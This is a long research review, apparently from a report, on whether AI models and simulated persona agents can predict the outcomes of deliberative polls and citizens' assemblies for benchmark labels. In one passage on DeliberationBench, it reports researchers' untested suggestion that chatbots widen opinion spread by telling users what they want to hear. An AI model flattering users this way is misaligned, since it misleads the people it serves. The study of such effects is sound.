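A benchmark team wants to give a model a new item and get back the public's considered answer. The reward model cannot do this because it needs someone's written opinion on that item, so the team would have to collect opinions on all 1,800 undeliberated items. The reward model's scores can also be compared only for the same person and question. A higher score for a statement about refugees than for one about the minimum wage does not mean that the person agrees with it more.

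The team could get around this second problem by having the model compare two opposite statements, such as "We should take in fewer refugees" and "We should not take in fewer refugees." But the comparison would mostly recover each person's initial view, so the result would be close to the no-change baseline. People usually make their position clear when they write an opinion. In the Habermas Machine data, even a crude measure of which side a text took correlated at 0.64 with the writer's rating before deliberation.

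People can also come to agree on a statement without changing sides, because the Habermas Machine can adjust the wording. In the group that considered speed limits, one of three participants wanted lower limits, partly to reduce pollution. The consensus statement called the current limits appropriate, but added stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fuel and pollution. In two-thirds of cases, participants in the experiments said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did, but they reported changing their view in far fewer. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. A benchmark item has fixed wording, so a model cannot use any skill it has at finding acceptable compromises.

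*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, since Habermas did not think deliberation should be structured toward consensus. Some items will remain divisive however long people discuss them, and a benchmark should record that disagreement.

The ratings before and after each session would allow a more direct test. A team could train a model to predict a group's final ratings from its members' initial ratings and written opinions, then compare its predictions on whole topics withheld from training with the no-change baseline. The training labels would be opinions after deliberation rather than approval of a text.

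### Stand-ins for absent participants

*Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator saves a human mediator's time but not the participants', who still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do part of this work as *digital representatives*, each standing in for a particular person.

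They argue that the best test of a stand-in is whether the group reaches an equivalent outcome. Requiring the same words as the real person would be too strict, because much of a person's phrasing has no effect on the final statement. Comparing single contributions can also be too lenient, because small errors may build up over several rounds. They therefore measure

discrepancy = difference between the expected payoff with real participants and with stand-ins

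where a person's payoff is how much he or she would agree with the final statement. In theory, a good stand-in keeps the discrepancy small for every mediator and every measure of payoff under consideration. The experiment used one mediator, the Habermas Machine, and estimated payoffs with a smaller reward model instead of asking people.

Jarrett and colleagues split 1,662 Habermas Machine discussions, which had 2,290 participants, into 1,332 for training and 330 for testing. No participant or question appeared in both sets. This is stricter than withholding only people or only questions, although related questions could still appear in both.

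The stand-ins wrote only the critiques. They received the question, the person's real opinion on it, the draft group statement, and the person's opinions and critiques on other questions. These earlier texts helped much more than demographic details did. In one example, about taxing large fortunes, the real participant supported a tax but warned, "as I said earlier," that a severe one would drive wealthy people away. The 30-billion-parameter stand-in made the same point, while the 1-billion-parameter one simply agreed with the draft. The phrase "as I said earlier" shows that the concern was already in the opinion the model had read. The model had to recognize that the concern still applied to the draft, which is easier than foreseeing a change of mind.

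Estimated payoffs fell little or not at all when fine-tuned models stood in for one person or the whole group, but they dropped significantly when the models were not fine-tuned. Jarrett and colleagues also had a language model compare the resulting group statements with the originals. With one person replaced, even the weakest stand-in, the small model without fine-tuning, came within 13% of the best possible score, probably because the Habermas Machine tends to disregard unusual critiques. With everyone replaced, its gap grew to 30%, and the large fine-tuned model did notably better.

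Replacing one person is therefore too easy a test, and it would also be too easy on a benchmark that records majority verdicts. If a panel of 13 splits 9 to 4, replacing one member cannot change the verdict, however inaccurate the stand-in is. A team should replace the whole panel and check whether the verdict stays the same. It should also compare each stand-in's results with those from resubmitting the person's original opinion. The method cannot yet label new items without people, because a real person still has to write an opinion on each one. Jarrett and colleagues intend it for simulations, and say that anything developed with it needs testing on real people.

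### Predicting policy choices in Brazil

The best-known experiment with a model that predicts choices between policies directly is from Brazil. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) studied *augmented democracy*, the idea that software agents could express citizens' preferences on many separate proposals, so that citizens would not have to choose between whole party programs. During the 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals on a website. The 67 proposals came from the programs of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro.

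The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants, along with details such as age, education and political orientation. They then used the models to predict the other half's choices. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 77% of the time, and three others were right about 70% of the time. The researchers compared the models with a *bundle rule*, which assumes that people on the left choose Lula's proposals and people on the right choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction.

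This test withheld people but not proposals, so the training data contained other people's choices about the same proposals. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, the 2026 dissertation that reprints the study, describes it as predicting preferences on proposals that people have not yet evaluated, which is true only of the individuals in the test. Each proposal appeared about 130 times on average in the training half, enough to show roughly how popular it was. Always choosing the more popular proposal would have been a tougher baseline than the bundle rule, and it might explain much of the models' success with proposals from the same candidate.

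The predictions helped most with estimates for the whole group of 267. For each proposal, Gudiño and colleagues calculated a win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. They used R², the squared correlation, to measure how closely win rates from a small sample matched those from all participants. A random 5% sample, about 13 people, had an R² of about 30%. Adding predicted choices for about 50 more people raised it to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

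The large gain is plausible because 13 people provide only about 13 comparisons per proposal, so chance strongly affects the win rates. But R² would not reveal some errors, such as the model pulling every win rate halfway toward 50%. A team that wants the level of support, and not only the ranking of proposals, would still need a correction such as prediction-powered inference.

Gudiño and colleagues found even larger gains when they predicted additional choices by people already in the sample. This task is closer to labeling new items, but they report the gains for group estimates, not accuracy on unseen proposals. All six models were more accurate for liberals and for people with college degrees. Benchmark labels could have the same imbalance, especially if the volunteers who supply the training data are also disproportionately liberal or college-educated.

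The dissertation's next study, on parties rather than citizens, uses Swiss lawmakers' legislative records to build an agent for each lawmaker. Agents from the same party then deliberate, and the study examines whether their joint statements cover more of the party's internal views than its official communications do. A wider range of views would make the statements more representative, but it would not show that real lawmakers would have reached the same conclusions.

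### How much deliberation the records contain

The table shows what people did before they gave the answers used as labels. None of these datasets records people talking to one another, and none of the procedures included briefing materials or questions to experts.

| Source of the records | What people did first | What the labels record | Opinion on the issue measured afterward? |
|---|---|---|---|
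| Bakker and colleagues | Wrote an opinion | Agreement with AI-written statements | No |
| Tessler and colleagues | Wrote an opinion and criticized a group statement | Rankings of AI-written statements | Yes |
| *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* | Wrote an opinion and read a summary of other people's | Ratings of the summary | No |
| Gudiño and colleagues | Read two short proposals | Choice between the proposals | No |

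The Brazilian choices are ordinary survey answers. The Habermas Machine experiments come closest to deliberation, since participants responded to other people's views, though only through the machine, and some changed their minds. But they had little opportunity to learn new facts, unlike the participants in America in One Room. If learning caused some of the opinion shifts at that event, a model trained on Habermas Machine records would have no examples of it.

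The procedure is cheap enough, though, that a team might use it on every item. A group of five can complete three questions in an hour. At £15 an hour each, the average pay in the 2022 study, participants' pay comes to £25 per item, or £50,000 for 2,000 items. But a single group of five is a poor guide to public opinion. If 60% of the public would support a proposal after this process, a majority of a random group of five would support it only about 68% of the time, even if the members did not influence one another.

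The team could still use these results in place of a quick survey and correct them with the 200 full deliberations. The results may or may not be closer to the deliberated verdicts than ordinary survey answers are, but the team could find out by collecting both for the same 200 items.

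## Surveys before and after deliberation: how far final opinions can be foreseen

Deliberative polls record both a quick answer and a considered one, so they can show how well the first predicts the second. One person's quick answer predicts very little of their considered answer, mostly for reasons unrelated to deliberation. In a large group, the average quick answer usually predicts most of the average considered answer, so it is hard to improve on a baseline that assumes no change.

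### Individuals change places

Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If the first and last both soften, the group might finish at 4, 5 and 6. If they persuade each other, it might finish at 6, 5 and 4. The average and the spread are the same either way, but in the second case the original opponent becomes the strongest supporter. Goyal and colleagues call this reordering *opinion mixing* and measure it with Kendall's τ, which is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

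Their main data come from two polls run with Meta, the Meta Community Forums. The 2022 forum surveyed 6,342 people in 32 countries about bullying and moderation in virtual reality, and the 2023 forum surveyed 1,529 people in four countries about generative AI. In both, τ was lower among participants than in the control group on nearly every question (69 of 71 and 41 of 44). But the median differences were only 0.043 and 0.053, so deliberation reversed the order of about two or three more pairs in every 100.

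Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra mixing as genuine reconsideration. It could also arise if participants' opinions moved closer together, making it easier for random variation to reorder them. This might contribute to the 2023 result, but on the typical question in 2022, participants' opinions lost less of their spread than the control group's and still mixed more.

To see how well a first answer predicts a last one, it helps to convert these results into an ordinary correlation. If *c* is the correlation between people's first answers and their later changes, and the answers are equally spread out both times, then

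correlation between first and last answers = 1 − 2*c*²

In the 2022 forum, *c* was −0.59 for participants, which gives a correlation of 0.30 between first and final answers. (If everyone answered at random both times, *c* would be −0.71 and the correlation would be 0.) Allowing for the change in spread raises the correlation to about 0.33, compared with 0.37 in the control group. For the 2023 forum, the same calculation gives about 0.44 for participants and 0.49 for the control group. Squared, these correlations mean that participants' first answers accounted for roughly 11% of the variance in their final answers in 2022 and 19% in 2023. Without deliberation, the shares would have been roughly 14% and 24%. These figures are rough because they combine medians taken across many questions.

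The low correlations between the control groups' two answers also limit how accurate any other predictor could be. If the 2022 control group's answers differed only because of noise, a perfect measure of everyone's stable opinion would correlate with single answers at √0.37, or about 0.61, and explain 37% of the variance. A model that explained 25% of the variance in individual final answers would therefore be quite good.

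Some participants have no opinion before deliberation from which to predict their final one. In Shaping Our Future, the online deliberation among US colleges, "no opinion" made up 14% of responses before deliberation and 3% afterward. In the 2022 forum, the share fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among participants but only from 9.4% to 7.6% in the control group. Goyal and colleagues exclude these responses from their measures, so the figures above cover only people who started with an opinion.

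First answers probably predict final answers better when people know the subject. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, studied an online deliberative poll held in January 2004, during the US presidential primaries. It covered the Iraq war, trade and the economy, on which many participants already had firm views. On average, participants gave the same answer before and after deliberation on 4.4 of nine questions. That figure isn't directly comparable with results from the Meta forums, because the questions had five-point scales, which make identical answers more likely. But opinions about rules for virtual reality, which few people had ever needed, could well be less settled than opinions about a war.

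### Averages move less

The group average changes little when individuals move in opposite directions. In Westwood's data, about a quarter of participants became more extreme on a typical question and about a quarter became less extreme. Across the nine questions, the average answer shifted by a mean of only 0.16 points on the five-point scale, ignoring direction. The average crossed the midpoint on two questions, and in both cases it had started within 0.06 points of the midpoint.

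The spread of opinion is harder to foresee. In the control group of the 2022 forum, opinions converged slightly on 69 of 71 questions, apparently because people who answer twice tend to moderate their answers. Among participants, disagreement grew on 28 questions and shrank on 43. In the 2023 forum, disagreement among participants grew on only four of 44 questions. A benchmark that records how divided people remain would need a prediction of this change for each item, and surveying people twice without deliberation would barely help predict where disagreement will grow.

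### How table-mates affect an answer

Some of the movement in opinion may depend on whom a participant happens to meet. A field experiment tested this on June 26, 2010, when the nonprofit AmericaSpeaks brought nearly 3,000 people together in 19 US cities for a town hall on reducing the federal deficit. Participants spent most of the day at tables of eight to ten, each with a facilitator, working through 42 spending cuts and tax increases. Experts ranging from very liberal to very conservative had vetted the materials. The organizers assigned seats at random, so any systematic link between a table's politics and its members' later opinions must come from what happened that day.

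For *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather Than Polarization* (2019, appendix), Esterling, Fung and Lee asked participants to rate six policies from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on arrival and again at the end. Four of the policies divide liberals from conservatives, and the researchers used the first ratings of these four to place each person on a left–right scale. They then checked whether people with more conservative table-mates finished further to the right than expected from their own first answers.

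The estimated effect was 4.5 times its standard error in the full model and 3.6 times in a simpler one, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But with around 2,000 people answering, ratios of this size mean that the effect accounts for only about 1% of the remaining differences between individuals. When the researchers tested the six policies separately, the effect was clear for taxing the rich and cutting defense but not for the other four, and they found no significant effect across the set after correcting for multiple tests. They attribute this to noise in the answers to single questions. A person's own first answer, by contrast, was "extremely predictive" of the last one.

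The experiment gives little support to a simple forecasting rule, suggested by some research on group polarization, that tables move further in the direction they already lean. At 24 of the 339 tables, everyone started on the same side of the political center, and none of ten tests showed that these people had become more extreme than others. At tables where nobody opposed the prevailing view of a particular policy, 454 of 1,088 answers changed. These changes tended to reinforce the table's view in two of eight comparisons, weakened it in two and had no clear direction in four. Many people had already chosen the most extreme answer, which may hide some polarization.

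A benchmark team mainly needs to know what another discussion group would have concluded about the same policy. The table below gives the averages for the whole event and estimates of how often a single group of nine would end up on the same side of the midpoint as the event average. The estimates assume that the group is drawn at random from all the participants and that its members do not influence one another.

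| Policy | Average before | Average after | One table matches the whole event | Two tables agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise taxes on the rich | 3.86 | 3.92 | 97% | 94% |
| Cut defense spending | 3.51 | 3.93 | 98% | 96% |
| Cut other federal programs | 3.16 | 3.21 | 65% | 55% |
| Cut entitlements | 2.63 | 2.86 | 60% | 52% |
| Raise taxes on the rich and the middle class | 2.43 | 2.50 | 87% | 77% |
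| Introduce a federal sales tax | 2.50 | 2.36 | 91% | 83% |

None of the six averages crossed the midpoint, so the no-change baseline predicts every label correctly for the event as a whole. But on cutting programs and entitlements, two tables would agree on the label only slightly more than half the time. The average of nine people's final answers typically differs from the average for the whole event by about half a point. That is more than the largest shift of the day (0.42 points, on defense), so with tables this small, who is seated affects the average more than deliberation does.

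Single tables are somewhat less reliable still because people at the same table influence each other, which pushes their answers in the same direction and doesn't cancel out. If discussion produced a correlation of 0.05 between the final answers of people at the same table, the chance that a table matched the whole event would fall from 91% to 87% on the sales tax and from 65% to 63% on cutting programs. The team can reduce both problems by putting each item to several tables. It should also use tables from several places, since most of the uniformly liberal tables were in liberal cities and most of the uniformly conservative ones were in conservative cities.

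The shifts may not be the same size in a representative sample. AmericaSpeaks recruited volunteers, 81% of whom were very interested in politics, compared with 41% in a telephone survey of the public at the same time. There was also no control group for the opinion shifts.

### What people hear in the room

The regression on Shaping Our Future that linked opinion shifts to support expressed in the room also included measures of discussion quality. Goyal and colleagues had a language model rate each statement from 1 to 5 for *justification*, meaning examples or anecdotes supporting the speaker's point, and for *novelty*. Each extra point of expressed support went with a rise in the room's opinion of about 1.6 points when justification was average and about 2.1 points when it was one point above average. Novelty made no detectable difference.

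People may speak in favor of a proposal because the briefing has already won them over. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for people who had said nothing about the item, who made up 28% of a room on average. Expressed support was still associated with a rise of 1.2 points, but the regression explained only 21% of the variation between rooms, compared with 53% for all participants. The association among silent participants makes it more plausible that listening changes minds, although they had read the same briefing as the speakers and the event had no control group.

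Westwood reached a similar conclusion by mapping who spoke to whom. In the 2004 poll, 264 people in 15 groups talked by voice chat for five one-hour sessions. Coders identified arguments addressed to a particular person and rated how well the speakers had justified them. On each of the four issues with enough data, each additional justified argument from a more liberal participant was associated with a move of 0.2 to 0.3 points to the left on the five-point scale. Arguments from more conservative participants were associated with smaller moves to the right on three of the issues. People did not choose whom to argue with at random, so some of this may reflect who attracts arguments rather than the arguments' effects.

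Learning facts did not predict opinion change in that poll. This casts some doubt on estimating informed opinion from the political views of knowledgeable people, a method based on the assumption that what people gain from deliberation is knowledge. However, Westwood notes that many deliberative polls cover obscure policy questions on which participants start with almost no information. Knowledge may matter more in those polls.

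A model that predicts verdicts on new items could estimate which arguments people are likely to raise, and perhaps which are easiest to justify, but not whether someone in a given room will make a particular argument well, or to whom. Over many rooms, this variation between rooms should largely average out, leaving whatever is specific to the item. Item-specific differences were substantial at Shaping Our Future, where average shifts differed by up to 1.3 points (on the 0–10 scale) between the eight agenda items, even after adjusting for starting opinions and the content of the discussion. A benchmark model would have to learn to predict such differences from the item's text.

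### Chatbot conversations as a cheap proxy

If people change their opinions because they hear arguments, a chatbot might produce similar shifts at much lower cost. DeliberationBench tests this, although Hewitt and colleagues designed it to judge whether chatbots influence people in a desirable way, not to forecast deliberation. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals on their topic before and after a conversation with the model. Three-quarters discussed the topic, for ten minutes on average, and the rest discussed travel.

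The average shifts after these conversations were positively associated with those in the earlier deliberative polls, both for the 29 proposals on US politics (*p* = 0.02) and for the 36 on AI chatbots (*p* = 0.01). The association was not significant among people who had talked about travel (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26). This suggests that the resemblance came from discussing the topic rather than from answering the survey twice or using a chatbot. But the travel group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect.

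Hewitt and colleagues show the correlations only in a chart, but their size can be roughly estimated from the *p*-values. If the proposals were independent, the correlations would be about 0.43 and 0.42. Proposals on the same topic are not independent, so the true correlations may have been higher. Noise in both sets of averages also weakens the association. A team could reduce the noise in the chatbot averages by recruiting more people, but the labels it was trying to predict would still contain the noise of a single poll.

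A significant association means only that the correlation is probably not zero. With 2,000 proposals, a correlation of 0.06 would reach *p* = 0.01, but the chatbot would predict the direction of the deliberative shift correctly only about 52% of the time if shifts in both directions were equally common. With a correlation of 0.43, it would be correct about 64% of the time. The chatbot shifts would then explain about 18% of the variance in the deliberative shifts, which would reduce the typical error by only 10%.

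The effect on labels is even smaller, because most items are not close enough for a modest predicted shift to change their label. Suppose that shifts in support average zero across items, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the chatbot conversations produce a shift one standard deviation above average on one item. With a correlation of 0.43, the best prediction is that deliberation will raise support for that item by 4.3 points, give or take 9.

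| Support before | Chance of a majority after deliberation, without the chatbot result | With the chatbot result |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 7% | 12% |
| 46% | 34% | 51% |

For the first item, the predicted label is no in both cases. For the second, it changes from no to yes, but the new label is barely better than a coin flip. The team can still use the chatbot result to identify this item as worth an actual deliberation.

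The conversations also widened the spread of opinion, raising the standard deviation of answers by about 0.1 points, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because chatbots tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this, and the increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group (*p* = 0.07). The difference between the conversations and the polls hardly matters for majority labels. If the average rating is 6 and the standard deviation is 3, about 63% of people are above the midpoint, and a standard deviation of 3.24 lowers this to 62%. The difference matters more for a benchmark that reports how divided people are.

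Choosing a different chatbot would probably not help, since the six models did not differ significantly in how they moved opinion. The method also requires many conversations. Hewitt and colleagues used roughly 3,000 for 65 proposals, so 2,000 proposals would take more than 90,000. A team might do better to run such conversations only on closely divided items and use the deliberated subset to decide how much weight to give the results.

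### Votes that change for other reasons

Deliberative polls keep the wording of each item fixed, but citizens' assemblies often write and revise their own proposals, so a vote can change even if nobody's opinion does. In *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025) examined this in a three-day assembly they organized, where 19 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology discussed how to make the campus more sustainable. Everyone wore a microphone, and a language model searched the transcripts for each student's remarks on each proposal.

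The students drafted 29 recommendations and took a preliminary vote on the second day. On the third day they questioned experts, revised the drafts and voted again. Sixteen recommendations received the required 80% support. A neutral vote counted the same as a vote against, so if all 19 students voted, four neutral votes were enough to defeat a recommendation.

One draft said that MIT should divest its endowment from fossil fuels. It passed the preliminary vote but failed after the students added the words "within the next 5 years." Poole-Dayan and colleagues traced the reasoning of one student who switched from agree to neutral. On the first day, the student had argued for divesting slowly, to protect funding for research and for lower-income students. The new deadline was a step in that direction, so a model given the student's opinion and the revision might well have predicted continued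 support. But the student talked to an expert who said that fossil fuels were such a small part of the endowment that selling them would achieve little.

The student had already heard on the second day of the assembly that the holdings were small, but had still thought divestment was a worthwhile gesture. The expert changed what the student concluded from that fact. This is only one case, but it fits the finding from Shaping Our Future that novelty mattered less than justification.

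Six other students withdrew their support. In the survey after the assembly, three said that their opinion had changed, and three said that the assembly's central question had affected their voting strategy. That question asked for actionable recommendations that would make MIT a leader in campus sustainability, so a student could favor divestment and still vote against including it. The strategic votes could have decided a closer vote, but they probably did not decide this one, since four changes of opinion would have been enough to defeat the proposal.

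*From Dialogue to Decision* (Poole-Dayan, 2025), a thesis on the same assembly, identifies edits to recommendations, evolving opinions and strategic shifts as the main causes of vote changes. Only evolving opinions involve a change of mind about a fixed item. A model that is given only an item's text and the final vote cannot distinguish these causes, and it might wrongly learn from the divestment vote that the students opposed divestment in principle.

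A team that wants labels from an assembly should therefore record the exact wording at each vote and ask participants privately, in a separate question, whether they support the proposal itself. It can't recover this information from most published reports. Assemblies usually report only the recommendations that passed, so a model's training data would include hardly any rejected proposals if it came from those reports.

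## Simulated participants compared with real deliberative polls

A language model can also simulate the participants. If persona agents reached the verdicts real people would, a team could get a verdict on any item within minutes, even one nobody has been surveyed on. Researchers have compared agents with the participants in two real deliberative polls and a dozen citizens' assemblies. In both polls, the agents usually predicted the change in opinion less accurately than a baseline that assumes no change.

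### The case for simulation

In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, Rountree and Gastil (2026) argue that organizers should use simulated deliberations to complement real ones. For example, a health official facing a new epidemic could simulate a debate about quarantine rules in minutes and ask affected communities to comment on it within three days. New facilitators could practice on simulated groups, and a town that can't afford a citizens' assembly could at least see how the arguments might develop.

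Rountree and Gastil also say that simulations should support human judgment, not replace it, and that nobody should use them to avoid consulting marginalized groups. Language models learn mostly from people who write online, so the agents may leave out some views and caricature others. Rountree and Gastil leave open whether simulated groups behave like real ones, and suggest comparing the opinion shifts in each. Other projects already give agents a larger role. In *Habermolt*, for example, agents deliberate on behalf of users.

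Labeling a benchmark requires a more accurate simulation than most of these uses do, because a label is useful only if the agents reach the verdict that people would. A facilitator can learn something from an implausible simulated participant, and a list of arguments is useful even if the agents weigh them badly.

### A nuclear poll replayed with agents

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers surveyed the participants before giving them any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. They released individual records from the first survey, which allowed Jang and colleagues to build agents based on real respondents.

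Six language models each simulated 498 agents, whose mix of initial opinion, sex and age matched the panel's. Each agent's prompt gave one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not that person's answer. The agents answered the survey privately, read a short summary of each side's case and answered again. They then debated in 83 groups of six. In each of three rounds, every agent read the transcript so far and spoke once.

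The table shows the percentage in favor of resuming construction, among those who chose a side. The last two columns give final results from variations described below.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue | After discussion, told the real first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
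| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The agents started from 29% to 89% in favor, and after the discussion all six models had a majority for halting. All six would therefore have given a benchmark item the wrong label, although GPT-4.1-mini came within a percentage point of the right one.

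The models' errors arose at different stages. Information raised the real panel's support by about two points but lowered support in five of the six models, by as much as 28 points. In four models, the agents' support was at least 18 points below the real panel's before discussion began. GPT-6-luna and Qwen were within about four points of the panel at that stage, but their support fell by 18 points during discussion, while the panel's hardly changed.

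The agents usually ranked groups correctly by their support for nuclear power. When two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points in the first survey, the agents put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, depending on the model. But the simulated average for a group was off by 10 to 32 points. A team could perhaps use such agents to guess which groups will be more favorable, but not whether a majority will be in favor.

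### What moved the agents

Agents may change their answers after a debate without having been persuaded by it. To check, Jang and colleagues ran a *sealed monologue*, in which the same agents speak for three rounds but each sees only its own earlier statements. If the agents were influencing one another, hiding the others' statements should change the result. The final shares differed from those after discussion by at most nine points, and all six models again favored halting.

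A larger experiment on other Korean policy questions gave a similar result. When groups began with three agents on each side, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides in debate, depending on the model, and 39% to 44% did so in sealed monologues. For five of the six models, the average number of agents on each side at the end differed between the two conditions by less than half an agent per group. With GPT-6-sol, groups also ended with similar splits on six of seven questions whether they began unanimously in favor, evenly split or unanimously against. The most likely explanation is that the model tends toward a particular answer to each question, and the agents move toward it as they generate text, regardless of who else is in the group. Discussion did have a small effect, since individual groups ended somewhat differently when the agents could hear each other.

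The agents also gave little weight to arguments attributed to other participants. Jang and colleagues showed each Shin-Kori agent an argument against its own position and varied only the argument's stated source. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was attributed to their own previous turn, 75% when no source was given, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, fewer agents switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when no source was given.

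How much the agents' opinions move depends heavily on the prompt. In the policy experiment, 48% of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides when the prompt for their first turn did not mention the position they had chosen in the survey. None did when the prompt included one line restating that position. In the other five models, adding the line reduced the share from 40–49% to 1–15%. Nothing in the theory of deliberation determines whether to include the line, so a team could get large opinion shifts or almost none from the same agents and arguments.

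Reading the transcripts would not reveal any of this. Two other language models scored GPT-6-sol's discussions on standard measures of quality, such as whether speakers justify their claims and respond to one another. Groups in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well as the others on every measure except appeals to the common good.

### Giving the agents real first answers

A team that had surveyed people on an item could give each agent its respondent's answer. When Jang and colleagues did this for Shin-Kori, the final shares moved closer to the panel's, and five of the six models produced a majority for resuming. But the simulation largely reproduced the survey data it was given. When an agent's given side differed from the one it had chosen after reading the summaries, it ended on the given side 88% to 100% of the time.

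The agents for the 36% of respondents who were undecided in the first survey received no such instruction. If all the instructed agents kept to their side, the final shares imply that only about 18% to 48% of the uninstructed agents chose resuming, depending on the model. Among the undecided respondents in the real panel, the figure was about 63%, assuming that nobody who started with an opinion switched. These rough estimates suggest that all six models predicted the wrong majority for the undecided respondents, whose final choices the first survey had not already supplied.

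Because the models had memorized the panel's decision, Jang and colleagues also tested whether this affected the simulation. They called the reactors "Garam units 1 and 2," removed the date and disguised several place names. After these changes, no model came more than two points closer to the real result, and three moved further from it. GPT-6-luna's final support fell from 45% to 19%. Memorization therefore doesn't explain why the agents failed, and it may have made three of the models look better than they were. The real names could also have helped legitimately, by cueing what a model had learned about Korean opinion on these reactors. A model may have neither kind of help on a new benchmark item.

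### How the no-change baseline did

The panel's support for resuming rose from 57.0% to 59.2%, so the no-change baseline misses by 2.2 points. The best simulated result in the table, 53.8%, misses by 5.4 points, even though those agents had been given the real first answers. With about 470 people on the panel, a second panel could easily have differed by three points by chance, so a simulation had almost no room to improve on the baseline.

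The baseline does well partly because of how the figures treat undecided people. The undecided share fell from 35.8% to 3.3%, so support for resuming construction rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, from a minority to a majority. On the three-way split between resume, halt and undecided, the no-change baseline puts 33% of people in the wrong category. When the agents could reserve judgment, they put 13% to 29% in the wrong category after the debate, so all six models beat the baseline by this measure. They did so mainly because most agents, like the real participants, chose a side. A simple rule that assumes undecided people will split like everyone else does much better still, with less than 4% in the wrong category.

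The simulation covered only one item, however many agents took part, so the six wrong labels are not independent failures and can't show how often simulations would mislabel a benchmark. The agents also had much less to work with than the real participants. They read about 340 Korean characters per side, while the participants had presentations, question-and-answer sessions with experts and moderated discussion over three days. The missing information may explain some of the gap, but it would not explain the sealed-monologue result, because both versions used the same summaries.

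### Agents that read a briefing for America in One Room

Wali and Tayyab tested agents on many more questions but left out the discussion. They created 526 personas from the participants in America in One Room, using 13 characteristics such as party, age, education and income. Each persona answered a question on a scale from 0 to 10, then answered it again with balanced briefing material, but not its earlier answer, in the prompt. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions this way. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20, and three other models answered the same 20 with only 100 personas.

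Wali and Tayyab compare the agents' average shift with the participants' and distinguish three kinds of failure. *Reversal* means the agents move in the opposite direction from people. *Overshoot* means they move in the right direction but much too far, and *rigidity* means they hardly move at all. The main results concern five questions about people in the other party, such as whether "they are not thinking clearly." A positive shift is supposed to mean more hostility.

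| | Average shift on five questions about the other party | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | −0.21 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Rigidity |

The average understates how much the participants' hostility fell. On one of the five questions, whether the other side has good reasons for its views, a higher score means *less* hostility. The participants' score on it rose by 1.01 points, which the average counts as an increase in hostility. With that question reversed, the participants' shift is about −0.62, three times as large. GPT-5.1's shift becomes +0.53, still in the opposite direction from the participants'. Gemini's becomes −1.31, about twice the participants' shift rather than 6.5 times.

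Comparing the shifts question by question avoids the problem, because it doesn't matter which direction counts as hostile. On average, GPT-5.1's shift differed from the participants' by 1.15 points and Gemini's by 1.34. The no-change baseline differed by 0.62 points.

If a model's simulated shifts are too large, Wali and Tayyab suggest running a small real poll and using it to scale them down. In a rough test on the same five questions, multiplying Gemini's shifts by 0.29 gives the best fit to the participants' shifts, with a skill score of 0.47 relative to the no-change baseline. But that factor was chosen using the participants' answers, and for a new item it would have to come from other questions. When each question's factor is fitted to the other four, the skill score falls to about 0.06. Gemini's simulated opinions moved more than a point on a question where participants did not move,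 and hardly moved on one where participants moved by a full point. A single scaling factor cannot correct both errors, though five questions are too few to settle whether the method works.

The 47 policy questions are closer to the items in a typical benchmark than the five questions about the other party. GPT-5.1 got the direction of change wrong on 12 of the policy questions and on four of the five about the other party. Even if it got the direction right on the other 35 policy questions, its accuracy on policy would be only about 74%. Its individual personas also changed their answers much less than real participants did. On the policy questions, 92% of the personas' answers moved by less than two points, compared with 52% of the participants' answers.

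### Is reading a briefing a fair test?

The agents in the main experiment only read the briefing, while the participants also spent a weekend in discussion, as Wali and Tayyab acknowledge. This difference matters most for the questions about the other party, because talking with its members may have softened participants' views more than any briefing could. No group of people read the briefing without attending the discussions, so nobody knows what answers the agents should have given after only reading it.

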